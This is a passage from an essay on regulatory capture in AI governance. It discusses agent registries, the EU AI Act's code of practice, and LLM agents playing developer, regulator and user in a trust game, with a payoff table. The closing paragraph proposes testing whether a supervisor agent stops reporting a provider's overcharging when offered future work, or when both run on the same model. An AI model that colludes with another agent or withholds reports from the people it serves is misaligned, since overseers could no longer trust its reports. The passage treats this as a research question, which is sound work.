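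Capture by agents themselves, which Reid and colleagues include in substrate capture, would be harder to recognise. A small share of wallets holds most of the agents registered on Ethereum, but owning many identities doesn't give anyone control over ERC-8004's rules. Better evidence would be a change to a registry's scoring that a group of agents had pushed for and that helped the group while making scores less accurate for everyone else.

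Public law also leaves some of these decisions to industry. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the EU's AI Act relies on technical standards and a voluntary code of practice to fill in its requirements. They warn that developers' discretion and industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. Governments also struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to challenge industry's proposals.

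Researchers have described the code of practice very differently. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that its drafters weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it demands extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, to which the Act itself pays relatively little attention. Both descriptions can be accurate, since industry may have resisted some duties and accepted others. Birhane and colleagues also criticise the European Commission for adopting industry's call to simplify the Act. The EU has since delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matches what industry wanted, but that doesn't establish capture, because officials may have had their own reasons for it.

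### Simulated regulators

Simulations could test capture more directly, because the experimenter knows exactly what the regulator knew. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents played a user deciding whether to trust an AI system, a developer deciding whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator deciding whether to enforce them. The table shows the payoffs when the user trusts the system and enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff only slightly. The regulator also gets a reward for catching a developer that breaks the rules.

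| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follows the rules | Is lenient | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks the rules | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 plus the reward |
| Breaks the rules | Is lenient | 4 | 4 |

In the model, a regulator facing an honest developer saves money by being lenient, but this leniency then makes it profitable for the developer to break the rules. Enforcing the rules against a dishonest developer benefits the regulator only if the reward for doing so is above 1, or above 5.5 when enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5. The regulator gets most of its payoff from users adopting AI, whether or not the AI is safe, because the model assumes that taxes on AI sales or public investment fund the regulator's work.

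In another version, users can see the regulator's reputation and trust the system only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator therefore gets a payoff of 0, while enforcing against an honest developer yields 3.5 if enforcement is cheap and −1 if it is expensive.

The agents didn't follow these incentives closely. When trust didn't depend on reputation, the theory mostly predicted trusting users, dishonest developers and lenient regulators. But GPT-4o users tended not to trust the system, and GPT-4o regulators often enforced the rules, especially when the reward was high. Making trust depend on reputation encouraged trust, safe development and enforcement in the single-round games with GPT-4o, but produced little trust with Mistral Large. Across all their tests, however, Buscemi and colleagues associate this conditional trust with more rule-breaking and leniency, so its effect seems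 to depend on the model and the set-up. GPT-4o and Mistral Large are also old models by now.

These experiments test leniency, not capture. The agents can't communicate, and the developer can't reward the regulator or hide information from it. A regulator in this game is lenient to avoid the cost of enforcement, as an underfunded agency might be, and would be lenient even if the developer had no influence over it.

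An experiment based on Tirole's model could test for capture itself. The experimenter could give a supervisor agent proof that a provider is overcharging, and count how often it reports this to the buyer. The provider would be able to message the supervisor and offer it future work in only some runs. If reports fell only in those runs, the offers would be the likely cause. The experimenter could then raise the supervisor's reward for reporting, to see whether honest reporting returns at the reward level the theory predicts. Another option would be to run both agents on the same AI model, to see whether the supervisor keeps quiet without any offer.
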